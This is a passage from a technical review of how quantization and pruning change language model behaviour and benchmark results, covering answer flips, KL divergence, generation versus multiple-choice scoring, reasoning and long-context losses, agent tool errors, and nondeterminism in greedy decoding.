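- Changed wrong answers: 13.2% of the 36.8% that were wrong is 4.9% of all questions.
- Gains: if changed answers landed on the other three options equally often, a third would become right, or 1.6% of all questions. The actual figure was 2.4%, about half of the changed wrong answers.

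The correct option must therefore have been the model's second choice more often than would be expected by chance. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, the difference between 3.2% and 2.4%.

The balance is only approximate. All fifteen 4-bit versions of the five chat models scored lower than their baselines on MMLU, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. The balance also tends to fail under heavier damage, because a large enough disturbance also changes answers that had a wide lead over the alternatives. When the researchers applied SmoothQuant to Llama-2-7B without chat training, 28.5% of marks flipped and accuracy fell by 8.0 points.

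### From probabilities to changed tokens

Many reports give only an average KL, which is hard to interpret alone. Felicio (2026) worked out how many token changes a given distance implies in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. The study covered 802 altered copies of 19 models on five collections of text. The alterations included quantization, pruning, removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights.

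Total variation was roughly equal to the share of most probable tokens that changed. The ratio of that share to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A total variation of 0.10 therefore means that about one in ten of the most probable tokens has changed.

A simplified case shows why the ratio is close to one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the more likely one has a logit higher by *g*. Its probability is then P = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Suppose also that compression raises or lowers this gap by a small amount *d* with equal probability, and that gaps of every size are equally common, with density ρ.

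The top-ranked token changes only if its lead over the second is smaller than *d* and the shift reduces that lead. This happens at a fraction ρd/2 of positions.

The same shift moves the leader's probability by about P(1 − P) × d, which is the total variation at that position. Averaging over all gaps gives ρd times the area under the curve P(1 − P). That area is ½, because it equals the total rise in P, from ½ to 1, as the gap grows from zero to infinity. The average total variation is therefore also ρd/2.

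Real text differs from this case in two ways that roughly offset each other. Small gaps between the top two tokens are more common than large ones, which raises the number of token changes for a given total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which raises total variation without changing which token is most likely.

For small changes, KL grows with the square of the disturbance, unlike the number of token changes. In the first text of the small example, moving 0.1 of probability from A to B gave a KL of 0.0223, while moving only 0.05 would give 0.0056, a quarter as much. Token changes therefore grow roughly with the square root of KL, so halving KL lowers the number of token changes by only about 29%.

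Felicio found that the factor in front of the square root varied from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. At a KL of 0.01, this means that between 1.3% and 5.7% of tokens change. Most of the variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose that every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another a quarter of the tokens have a KL of 0.04 and the rest have zero. Both texts have an average KL of 0.01, but the square roots average 0.1 in the first and 0.05 in the second, so the second would have about half as many token changes. Mathematics solutions resemble the second text because most of their tokens are almost certain and a few account for nearly all the divergence.

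KL is therefore safest for comparing versions of one model on one text. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. For the same model and text, KL ranked the two copies in the wrong order in 0.2% of cases. Across different models and texts, KL ranked them wrongly in 10.8% of cases and total variation in 1.3%.

The ratio for total variation is an observed pattern, so it may not hold for new models. In a follow-up with three models outside the main study, its median fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo on program code. Anyone who can run both models can skip the conversion and count token changes directly, which takes no more work than calculating a divergence.

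### Changed tokens and changed marks

Total variation over a whole vocabulary can be a poor predictor of flips on a benchmark. Qamar and colleagues compared two 4-bit formats for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Q4_0 uses 4 bits throughout, while Q4_K uses more bits for the most sensitive parts. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,530 MMLU questions.

| | Accuracy | Marks flipped | Total variation |
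|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.1% | | |
| Q4_K | 32.2% | 2.5% | 0.055 |
| Q4_0 | 32.1% | 2.9% | 0.221 |

Q4_0 moved four times as much probability but flipped hardly any more marks. This is partly because the researchers measured total variation over every token that could follow the prompt, while the mark depends only on the listed answers. They prove that grouping tokens into answers can reduce total variation but never increase it. Probability that moves between two ways of starting the same answer adds to total variation but doesn't affect the mark. The baseline also scored only seven points above guessing, which left little room for accuracy to fall.

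Compressed models that change similar shares of tokens can still score very differently. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B, each with a KL of 0.10 on GSM8K text and with nearly equal shares of changed tokens. The copy pruned by removing its smallest weights scored 33.3 points below the baseline on GSM8K, while the copy pruned with Wanda scored 4.8 points above it.

### When KL predicts the score

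People who download compressed models often choose the version with the lowest KL because running a full set of benchmarks on every version takes a lot of computation. Nikolić and colleagues tested this practice on 28 published versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model. They measured KL on Wikipedia text and averaged each version's scores on tests of coding, mathematics, following instructions and using software tools.

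The table shows the rank correlation between KL and the average score. A value of −1 means that a version with a higher KL always scored lower, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

| | All versions | Closest to the baseline | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.72 (28 versions) | 0.00 (17) | −0.80 (11) |
| Devstral | −0.86 (41 versions) | −0.24 (16) | −0.94 (25) |

KL was good at identifying badly damaged versions, most of which stored each weight in about 2 or 3 bits. It did not reliably rank the versions closest to the baseline, which are the ones most users would choose from. Perplexity, token changes and KL averaged in other ways gave much the same result.

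The second finding is less certain than the first. The researchers divided the two groups at a point where the correlation below it was not significant, so the finding partly reflects how they chose that point. As a check, they redefined the upper group as the versions that kept at least 99% of the baseline's score, and the correlations were again weak, at −0.07 and −0.23. But selecting models with similar scores weakens any correlation with the score. The groups were also small. For the 17 Qwen versions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.53 to 0.54.

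Noise in the scores is another possible reason. The 17 Qwen versions all scored between 70.7% and 73.1%, and the paper gives no error bars. If most of the differences were due to chance, no measure could have predicted them. The researchers also work at ByteShape, which publishes compressed models. The highest-scoring Qwen version was ByteShape's, and its KL was six times that of the version closest to the baseline.

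Their explanation for the pattern is stronger than the correlations, because it rests on their split of a score change into the number and direction of flips. With F flips in N questions and a share *f* of gains, subtracting the losses from the gains gives

change in score = (fF − (1 − f)F) / N = F × (2f − 1) / N

If 60 of 1,000 answers flip between right and wrong, and 40% of the flips are gains, there are 24 gains and 36 losses. The score therefore falls by 12/1,000, or 1.2 percentage points. If half of the flips were gains, the score would stay the same, and if 60% were, it would rise by 1.2 points.

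KL divergence tracked the number of flips better than their direction. Among the versions closest to the baseline, its correlation with the number of flips was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlation with the share of flips that were gains was −0.14 for Qwen and −0.41 for Devstral, and neither was significant.

The team also tested whether KL could predict failure on individual programming problems. Five Qwen versions had a KL 8% to 22% higher on the problems they failed than on those they solved, but this difference was too small to be useful. When exactly one of two versions solved a problem, it was the one with the lower KL on that problem only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

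### Is distance a kind of harm?

Dutta and colleagues' argument for measuring distance is strongest where people need the compressed model to give the same outputs as the baseline. For example, a company may have tested its software against the baseline's answers or stored them for reuse. It then has to review every changed answer, even if the new one is better.

The clearest case is speculative decoding, where disagreement between two models slows generation regardless of which model is better. To speed up a large model, a faster model, which can be a compressed copy of it, drafts several tokens for the large model to check together. The large model discards the draft from the first token it rejects. When the models sample their tokens, the chance that the large model accepts a drafted token is exactly one minus the total variation between their predictions. Felicio also used total variation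 to predict how many tokens the large model would accept under greedy decoding, with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%.

Distance from the original model is much weaker evidence for someone who only wants correct answers. It does not show whether the compressed model lost more correct answers than it gained, and some flips occur even without compression. Dutta and colleagues found that, among larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to get lower marks for their conversations, which is evidence that flips accompany real harm. But their comparison includes heavily quantized versions, and the results for Qwen and Devstral suggest that such versions can produce most of this kind of correlation.

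A small flip share shows that accuracy has barely changed, because accuracy can't change by more than the share of marks that flipped. Compressing Llama-2-70B to 8-bit weights with GPTQ flipped 0.26% of its marks on MMLU, so the model's accuracy there can't have fallen by more than 0.26 percentage points. When the flip share is large, accuracy may or may not have changed much, so testers have to compare losses with gains.

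### Uncertainty after compression

Compression can also change how certain a model is of its answers. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) measures this with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a list of plausible answers. The researchers use 1,000 multiple-choice questions to set a cut-off so that the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the cut-off 90% of the time. They then list every option above the cut-off for each of 1,000 new questions. The list should contain the correct answer about 90% of the time, and a longer list means the model is less certain. They also build lists using a second rule and average the two sets of results.

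Each question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". The table gives averages over five tasks.

| Version | Accuracy | Options listed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, baseline | 66.3% | 2.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 67.6% | 2.53 |
| Llama-2-13B, baseline | 60.7% | 2.60 |
| Llama-2-13B, 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 59.7% | 2.80 |
| Llama-2-7B, baseline | 47.1% | 3.09 |
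| Llama-2-7B, 4-bit weights and activations (QuaRot) | 22.0% | 5.65 |
| Llama-2-70B, baseline | 72.5% | 2.17 |
| Llama-2-70B, 4-bit weights and activations (QuaRot) | 66.5% | 2.54 |

Accuracy and certainty did not always change in the same direction. AWQ raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B but also lengthened its lists, although both changes are small and the table has no error bars. Across the nine models in the main comparison, quantizing only the weights to 4 bits never lengthened the average list by more than 0.24 options. Quantizing the activations to 4 bits as well did far more damage, especially to small models.

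Pruning sometimes raised uncertainty suddenly. On reading comprehension, the average list for Llama-3.1-8B grew from 1.13 options to 1.41 when Wanda removed 40% of the weights, and to 2.24 at 50%. Accuracy also fell from 81% to 62% between 40% and 50%, so an ordinary benchmark would also have revealed this failure.

The researchers found a new cut-off for each compressed model, so the lists show how much certainty a model has lost, but not whether a cut-off chosen for the baseline would still work after compression. Anyone who relies on a baseline cut-off should check it again on the compressed model.

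## Tests that make the model produce an answer

Most of the tests described so far score a model on answers that somebody else wrote. Users usually want the model to write the answer itself, and compression can make it worse at this while barely changing its multiple-choice scores.

### Why choosing and producing can differ

In multiple-choice scoring, the correct answer only has to be more probable than the other listed options, while in open generation it has to be more probable than anything else the model could write. The table shows made-up probabilities for a question with a one-token answer.

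| Next token | Listed as an option? | Baseline | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Most probable wrong option | Yes | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A wrong answer that is not an option | No | 0.30 | 0.35 |

With greedy decoding, the baseline writes the correct answer and the compressed model writes a wrong answer that isn't among the multiple-choice options. Both models pass the multiple-choice version because it compares only the listed answers.

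In a long answer, one mistake can spoil everything after it. If a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 99% of the time, it gets the whole solution right 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 97% per step, this falls to 54%. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, so the true effect is usually smaller.

### The same questions in three formats

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested whether pruning affects the two abilities differently. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and gave it 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a set of questions about passages of text. The model answered each question in three formats:

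- Open generation: the model read the passage and the question and wrote a short answer with greedy decoding.
- Options shown: the prompt also listed the correct answer and three wrong ones, and the model still had to write its answer.
- Multiple-choice scoring: a program picked the option with the highest log-likelihood.

The average drop, as a share of the accuracy that could be lost in each format, was 21% in open generation, 10% with the options shown and 5% in multiple-choice scoring.

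The team then looked only at questions that the baseline had answered correctly in both open generation and multiple-choice scoring. After pruning, many of these were right only by multiple choice:

| Language | Right only by multiple choice after pruning |
|---|---|
| English | 12% |
| Russian | 34% |
| Arabic | 35% |
| Swahili | 39% |
| Bengali | 50% |

These percentages count losses but not gains, because the group includes only questions the model answered correctly before compression. In English, overall accuracy in open generation fell by 1.1 points, so gains on other questions probably offset most of the losses. In Swahili, it fell by 21.3 points, which is clear damage.

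The multiple-choice test was also much easier. The baseline scored about 90% on it and 47% in open generation, partly because the wrong options were correct answers to other questions, and many would not have fitted the question at all. When Wen and colleagues instead chose wrong options spelled as similarly as possible to the right one, the average share of answers that survived only in multiple choice hardly changed (from 27.2% to 26.5%). Similar spelling doesn't make an option plausible, though, so a test with carefully written wrong options might have found more damage.

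### Has the model lost the answer?

Wen and colleagues argue that pruning usually demotes an answer instead of erasing it, and offer three kinds of evidence.

On questions that the pruned model got right only in multiple-choice form, the correct answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 among the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. On questions that the baseline had already failed, the median rank was 17.

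The second comes from letting the model generate more than one answer. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step, while greedy decoding keeps one. The team tried beam search with five answers and also drew ten answers at random, on 100 questions per language.

| | Baseline | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer was correct | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| At least one of ten random answers was correct | 57.0% | 56.3% |

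Pruning lowered greedy accuracy by 9.1 points but hardly changed how often the correct answer appeared among ten answers. With beam search, the drop was 2.9 points. For the 560 questions that the pruned model got wrong with greedy decoding, beam search found the correct answer to 20% and random sampling to 30%. Sampling found the correct answer to 59% of these questions in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu.

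The third is the effect of adding one solved example to the prompt. This cut the gap between the two models from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili, from 14.0 to 3.5 in Russian and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. In Bengali, the gap fell only from 10.0 to 7.5.

This is good evidence that the model came close to producing many of the lost answers. It is weaker evidence that the model still knows the facts, because the answers in TyDiQA come from a passage included in the prompt. A token can rank highly because the model has just read it, so the experiment tests reading more than memory. Having the right answer among ten candidates also doesn't help a user who can't tell which one is right.

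Some of the failures may come from the marking. Wen and colleagues' main example is the question "When were the Azores discovered?" The baseline wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The marking program rejected the pruned model's answer because it didn't contain the text of the expected answer. But 1427 is in the 15th century, so that answer was true but less precise. A solved example may help partly by showing the model how precise an answer should be.

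The pattern also depends on the model. It appeared in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, where 39% and 50% of the answers survived only in multiple-choice tests. In the smaller Qwen3 models, however, pruning lowered multiple-choice scores at least as much as open-generation scores, which looks more like a real loss of the answers. All the results come from pruning, so they don't show how often quantization has the same effect.

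### What removing layers damages

Layer pruning gives a more extreme example. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from several models, then retrained the pruned models on answers the original models had written.

After this retraining, Llama-3.1-8B kept 90% of its baseline scores on seven multiple-choice tests but only 63% on four tests of written output. It kept 76% on GSM8K, 75% on news summaries, and 63% and 39% on two programming tests.

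Part of the gap comes from guessing. Subtracting the chance level lowers the multiple-choice figure from 90% to between 76% and 84%, depending on whether one averages the scores or the percentages first. This narrows the gap with written output from 27 points to between 13 and 21. The remaining gap still fits von Rad and colleagues' finding that compression preserves factual recall better than reasoning.

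The team also tried training aimed at a single test, GSM8K. Removing eight layers cut Llama's score from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining all the remaining weights on the original model's solutions to GSM8K training problems raised the score to 51.5% at best. In the same experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%.

Shrestha and colleagues call this a favourable setting for recovery, but Llama scored higher on GSM8K, at 60.1%, after training on a broader set of prompts, even though that training updated only a small set of added weights. A shortened model can therefore relearn more than the 51.5% suggests, although neither kind of training restored the original score.

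A GSM8K score near zero could mean that the model can no longer do arithmetic, or that it can no longer write a readable solution. The team used three measurements to distinguish between these explanations.

The arithmetic probe gives the model a short question, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and tests only the next token, which must be a digit from 0 to 9. The researchers record the probability of the correct digit and whether it ranks first. Because the test ends after one token, a model that would repeat itself or run out of space while writing out a solution can still pass.

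Removing a quarter of the layers cut accuracy on this probe to an average of 29% across three model families, where guessing would score about 10%. After retraining, Llama scored 50%, down from 60% before pruning. So the damage included arithmetic itself. One pruned model wrote a sensible solution to a word problem about eggs but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192.

The parenthesis probe uses programming tests. The team ran the code that each model wrote and sorted the errors into unbalanced parentheses, undefined variables and other invalid syntax. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the unbalanced parentheses. One pruned model wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, closing a square bracket with a round one, in a program that otherwise looked normal. The results are harder to interpret than those of the arithmetic probe, because code cut off at a token limit also has unclosed brackets.

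The researchers also measured how often four-token sequences recurred in the output and how similar the outputs were to one another. When they removed certain layers from Qwen and Llama, scores in mathematics and programming dropped sharply while the text stayed mostly normal. When they removed layer 24 from Mistral, the model kept rambling after giving a valid answer, but its scores held up. Repetition therefore can't explain all the failures, though it accompanied some of them.

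### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer, which gives rounding errors many chances to change the answer. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested seven such models. Six were Qwen and Llama models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The seventh, QwQ-32B, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The five tests were GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, the programming test LiveCodeBench and 120 AIME problems.

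The table shows how many points the average score changed under the weight and activation methods the team recommends. In the first and last columns, the bit width applies to the weights, activations and KV cache.

| Model | 8 bits throughout | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 4 bits throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | −0.4 | −1.4 | −16.6 | −10.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | +0.1 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |
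| Llama, 8 billion | −0.1 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama, 70 billion | +0.4 | −2.6 | −7.2 | −3.4 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | +0.2 | −1.6 | −5.2 | −0.8 |

Liu and colleagues call a setting lossless if the average falls by no more than 1 point. They conclude that 8 bits throughout is lossless and that 4-bit weights are nearly so. The first conclusion fits the table, but the second is somewhat too favorable, because only one of the seven models stayed within 1 point with AWQ, the method they recommend for weights.

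A 1-point limit is also smaller than the standard error of the five-test average, which is about 1.3 points for the 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The error is that large mainly because AIME and GPQA-Diamond have so few questions. Sampling the answers also adds some variation between runs. Small changes in the table could easily be noise, unlike the losses of 10 points or more.

Storing only the KV cache in 4 bits lowered scores by less than 1 point in the five larger models. In the two smallest, the drop depended heavily on the method. One method cut the 7-billion-weight Qwen's average from 63.3% to 6.3%, while another cut it only to 61.6%. The difference came from a few extremely large values in the cache, which the second method handled separately.

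Accuracy fell more on harder problems. Converting QwQ to MXFP4 throughout lowered its GSM8K score from 96.3% to 95.2%, but lowered its AIME score from 73.3% to 32.5%. A tester who used only GSM8K would have concluded that the conversion did almost no damage.

The team also concludes that models trained with reinforcement learning are more fragile, but its results are mixed. QwQ lost more than the Qwen model of the same size with 3-bit AWQ, but less with 3-bit GPTQ and in all the 4-bit tests.

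Quantized models did not generally write longer answers. Answer length barely changed where accuracy barely changed, but answers tended to grow with 3-bit weights or 4 bits throughout, especially in the smallest model. The test stopped every answer at 32,768 tokens, so some of the heavy accuracy losses may have come from unfinished answers. Liu and colleagues don't report how many answers reached that limit.

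One example shows how a model can miss a small error even when it checks its work at length. The problem asked for an angle between three points, one of which was (−2, 1, −1). An MXFP4 version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model used −1 instead of −2 as that point's first coordinate. The rest of its method was sound, but it checked the calculation using the same wrong number and answered 126 degrees instead of 120.

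### Long inputs

A model may also have to find its answer in a very long text. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. They also tested the models on shorter writing tasks, such as biographies and stories.

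Averaged over all models and tasks, the two 8-bit methods lost less than 1 point. Among the 4-bit methods, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7 and bitsandbytes 6.9.

The losses grew with the length of the input. In one retrieval test, RULER, the model had to copy exactly a piece of information hidden in a long text. At 8,000 tokens, every quantized version did about as well as its baseline. At 128,000 tokens, average losses in the retrieval tests reached 23 points with 4-bit methods. A test with short inputs, or an average over all lengths, can therefore miss a serious fault.

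In a multilingual version of the test, accuracy fell more in other languages than in English. With 4-bit methods, accuracy in English fell by 2 to 5 points. With bitsandbytes, it fell by 14 points in other widely used languages and by 8 in languages with less online text.

Much of the bitsandbytes result comes from one model. On the multilingual test, Qwen-2.5-72B gained 0.6 points, while Llama-3.1-70B lost 59. In an average over five models, that loss alone accounts for nearly 12 points. The Llama result is strong evidence that bitsandbytes can fail badly on long inputs, but it isn't strong evidence that the method usually fails that way.

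The models also had to judge pairs of claims about whole books. The losses were smaller on this task, but the baselines scored only about 30%, and guessing would score 25%, so scores could fall only slightly before reaching chance.

### Coding and agents

An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a program that runs code, and use the results to decide what to do next. This gives it a chance to correct its own mistakes. In two 2026 studies, the agents' final scores changed little after compression, but their behaviour changed a lot.

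*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models on 115 competition problems, with three attempts at each. The models could run their code up to five times before giving a final answer. The paper found no statistically significant loss from 4-bit weights.

The lack of a significant change is not strong evidence that the models lost nothing, because they solved so few problems. The largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, succeeded in 48 of 345 attempts before quantization and 37 after AWQ. That drop of nearly a quarter was not significant after the team corrected for testing eight compressed versions.

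Before quantization, the smallest model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running some. After quantization with AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 after running some. This could mean that the quantized model needed feedback to fix its first attempt, or that it had started checking correct programs before submitting them. To find out which, one would have to grade the first program each version wrote.

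*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents on τ²-bench, where a second model plays the customer. An agent can make up to ten failed tool calls per conversation. In telephone support, 4-bit weights lowered Gemma-4-31B's score only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that named an unavailable tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of those calls named tools that only the customer could use, such as the airplane mode switch.

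The score stayed nearly level partly because the agent could recover after failed calls. Jang and colleagues rescored the saved conversations, counting a success only if the agent had made at most two failed calls, and the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. They did not run a new test with a stricter limit, and the rescoring revealed a large gap in only one of the ten combinations of model and task they studied. Extra failed calls are still a concern for a company whose system allows few retries.

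In this case, too, the quantized model had kept the ability to do the task. When the team followed each failed call with a prompt listing the available tools, calls to unavailable tools fell from 1,646 to 82 and the score rose to 71.3%.

### Failures that look like lost ability

In a test with written answers, a program or another model has to read and score them. If compression changes the form of an answer, the score can fall even though the model has solved the problem. In Singh's GSM8K example, a different marking rule more than doubled the score for the same answers.

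The danger is greatest when the marking rule affects the two models differently. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 20 small tasks about customer orders, in which a tool sometimes failed and the model had to try again. With one of the prompts, the 8-bit version submitted a calculation such as "200.0 * 0.5", where the instructions asked for a number, in 30 of its 38 successful runs. The 4-bit version did this in 3 of its 20 successful runs.

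The 8-bit version came out 28.3 points ahead when a lenient marking program worked out answers left as calculations, but 15.0 points behind when a strict program rejected them. Hu did not rerun either model, so the whole change came from the marking. With only 20 tasks, neither figure is precise, but the reversal shows why testers should save the full text of every answer.

The table lists common causes of false losses and ways to check for them.

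| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct but in an unexpected form | Mark the saved texts with a stricter and a more lenient rule, and read some of the losses |
| The model repeats itself | Count repeated sequences, and test the same skill with a one-token answer |
| The answer reached the token limit | Count unfinished answers from both models, and rerun those questions with a higher limit |
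| The model declined to answer | Count missing answers separately from wrong ones |
| The correct answer narrowly missed first place | Check its rank, or add the same solved example to both models' prompts |

A token limit can make a compressed model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a baseline finishes all 500 answers in a test and gets 400 right, while the compressed model gets 365 right and leaves 50 unfinished. If the compressed model gets 35 of those 50 right with a higher limit, it has lost no accuracy, but it has become slower, which partly defeats the purpose of compressing it. If it instead repeats the same sentence until it reaches the higher limit, raising the limit further won't help.

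Leaving out the unfinished answers would make the comparison unfair. Hard questions tend to need longer answers, so the compressed model would get an easier test than the baseline. Hu's study had a similar problem. When Hu scored each version only on the tasks it could complete without a tool failure, the 4-bit version scored 17.5 points higher. On the nine tasks that both versions could complete, the two scored the same.

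Missing answers can also look like lost knowledge. Mekala and colleagues found that biographies written by 4-bit models had slightly lower factual accuracy, mostly because responses with no checkable claim scored zero. In Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit quantization with bitsandbytes raised the share of such responses from 29% to 52%. This made the model less useful, but it did not necessarily make more false claims.

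A change of format can be harmful or harmless, depending on who or what uses the answers. A person can read "200.0 * 0.5", but a payment system that expects a number may reject it. Hu therefore recommends marking answers by the same rule that the system using them will apply.

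## Greedy decoding, repeated sampling and shared randomness

A model that samples its tokens can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If a compressed model and its baseline both sample, some of their answers will differ for reasons unrelated to compression. Greedy decoding removes this sampling randomness because the model always writes its most probable token. In practice, though, the same model's greedy answers can still change between runs, so a changed answer isn't necessarily due to compression.

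### Why greedy answers change

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. The effect is larger in BF16, which has only 7 bits for the digits of a number, than in FP16, which has 10, or FP32, which has 23.

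When a GPU splits a long sum into parts, the order in which it adds the numbers can change between runs, mainly because the software splits sums differently for different batch sizes (the number of requests it processes together). On a shared server, the batch size depends on other users' requests. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel work on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* corrects this explanation, reporting that the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave identical results every time.

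The resulting errors are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another set-up, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore wrote a different word, and each later word was predicted from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab used greedy decoding to generate 1,000 responses to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

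Running both models on a private machine doesn't fully solve the problem. A compressed model uses less memory, so the software may process more questions at once. Its answers may also finish at different times, which changes the batch size during the test. Changes in batch size may be why Kübler and colleagues saw some marks flip when they reran an uncompressed model with the same command.

### One model under 12 set-ups

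Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across these set-ups, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH-500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
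| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The reasoning models varied most on AIME, where their long answers give a changed token more chances to affect the result. A standard deviation of 9.15 points equals nearly three of the 30 questions. In BF16, the Qwen reasoning model's answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens on a typical AIME question, so a single greedy run is also poor evidence that compression makes answers longer.

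Responses with different text often reach the same final answer. In BF16, more than 90% of the Qwen reasoning model's MATH-500 responses differed between set-ups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was about one percentage point. In FP32, 2.2% of the responses differed.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run, although it takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing weights in 16 bits and converting them to FP32 just before each multiplication. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups.

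This remedy suits pruned models and models with only their weights quantized. It is less suitable when compression also rounds the activations so that the GPU can calculate in 8 bits. Running such a model in FP32 would remove part of the change the tester wants to measure.

Another remedy is to change the kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. But the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

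LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a program for serving models, and vLLM also supports it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output can cut a server's speed by 56%, because every request in the batch has to use the slower kernels. That slowdown is serious for a public service but often acceptable for a test. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding batches so that the server can use faster, standard kernels and still give repeatable results.

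Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee identical results when the number of GPUs changes, because that also alters the order of additions. This matters for compression because the smaller model often runs on fewer GPUs than the original. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) developed kernels that give identical results when a model is split across different numbers of GPUs.

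Even when the arithmetic is perfectly repeatable, a new wrong answer after compression can be weak evidence that the model has lost an ability. Suppose the baseline gives two words probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and compression reverses them. The text changes and may lead to a wrong answer, but running the baseline on a different GPU might have changed the text too.

### Greedy decoding can be the wrong test

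Most sampling programs have a setting called temperature, T, which divides the logits before softmax:

p(i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely. After "So long and thanks for", the probability of "all" rises from 44% at a temperature of 1 to 59% at 0.5. It approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, where sampling becomes greedy decoding.

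Developers usually recommend temperatures of about 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). One reason is that these models can get stuck repeating the same reasoning at low temperatures. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) explains that a model which returns to an earlier point in its argument tends to make the same choice again. Sampling can break the loop, but it doesn't correct the learning errors that caused it. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the test settings of 20 published reasoning models, 15 of which were tested at a temperature above zero.

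A greedy test can therefore measure a problem that users rarely see. If compression makes a model more likely to loop at temperature zero, its greedy score will fall even if it works normally at temperature 0.6. Liu and colleagues avoided this by sampling at 0.6 when they tested quantized reasoning models. They also set top-p to 0.95, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

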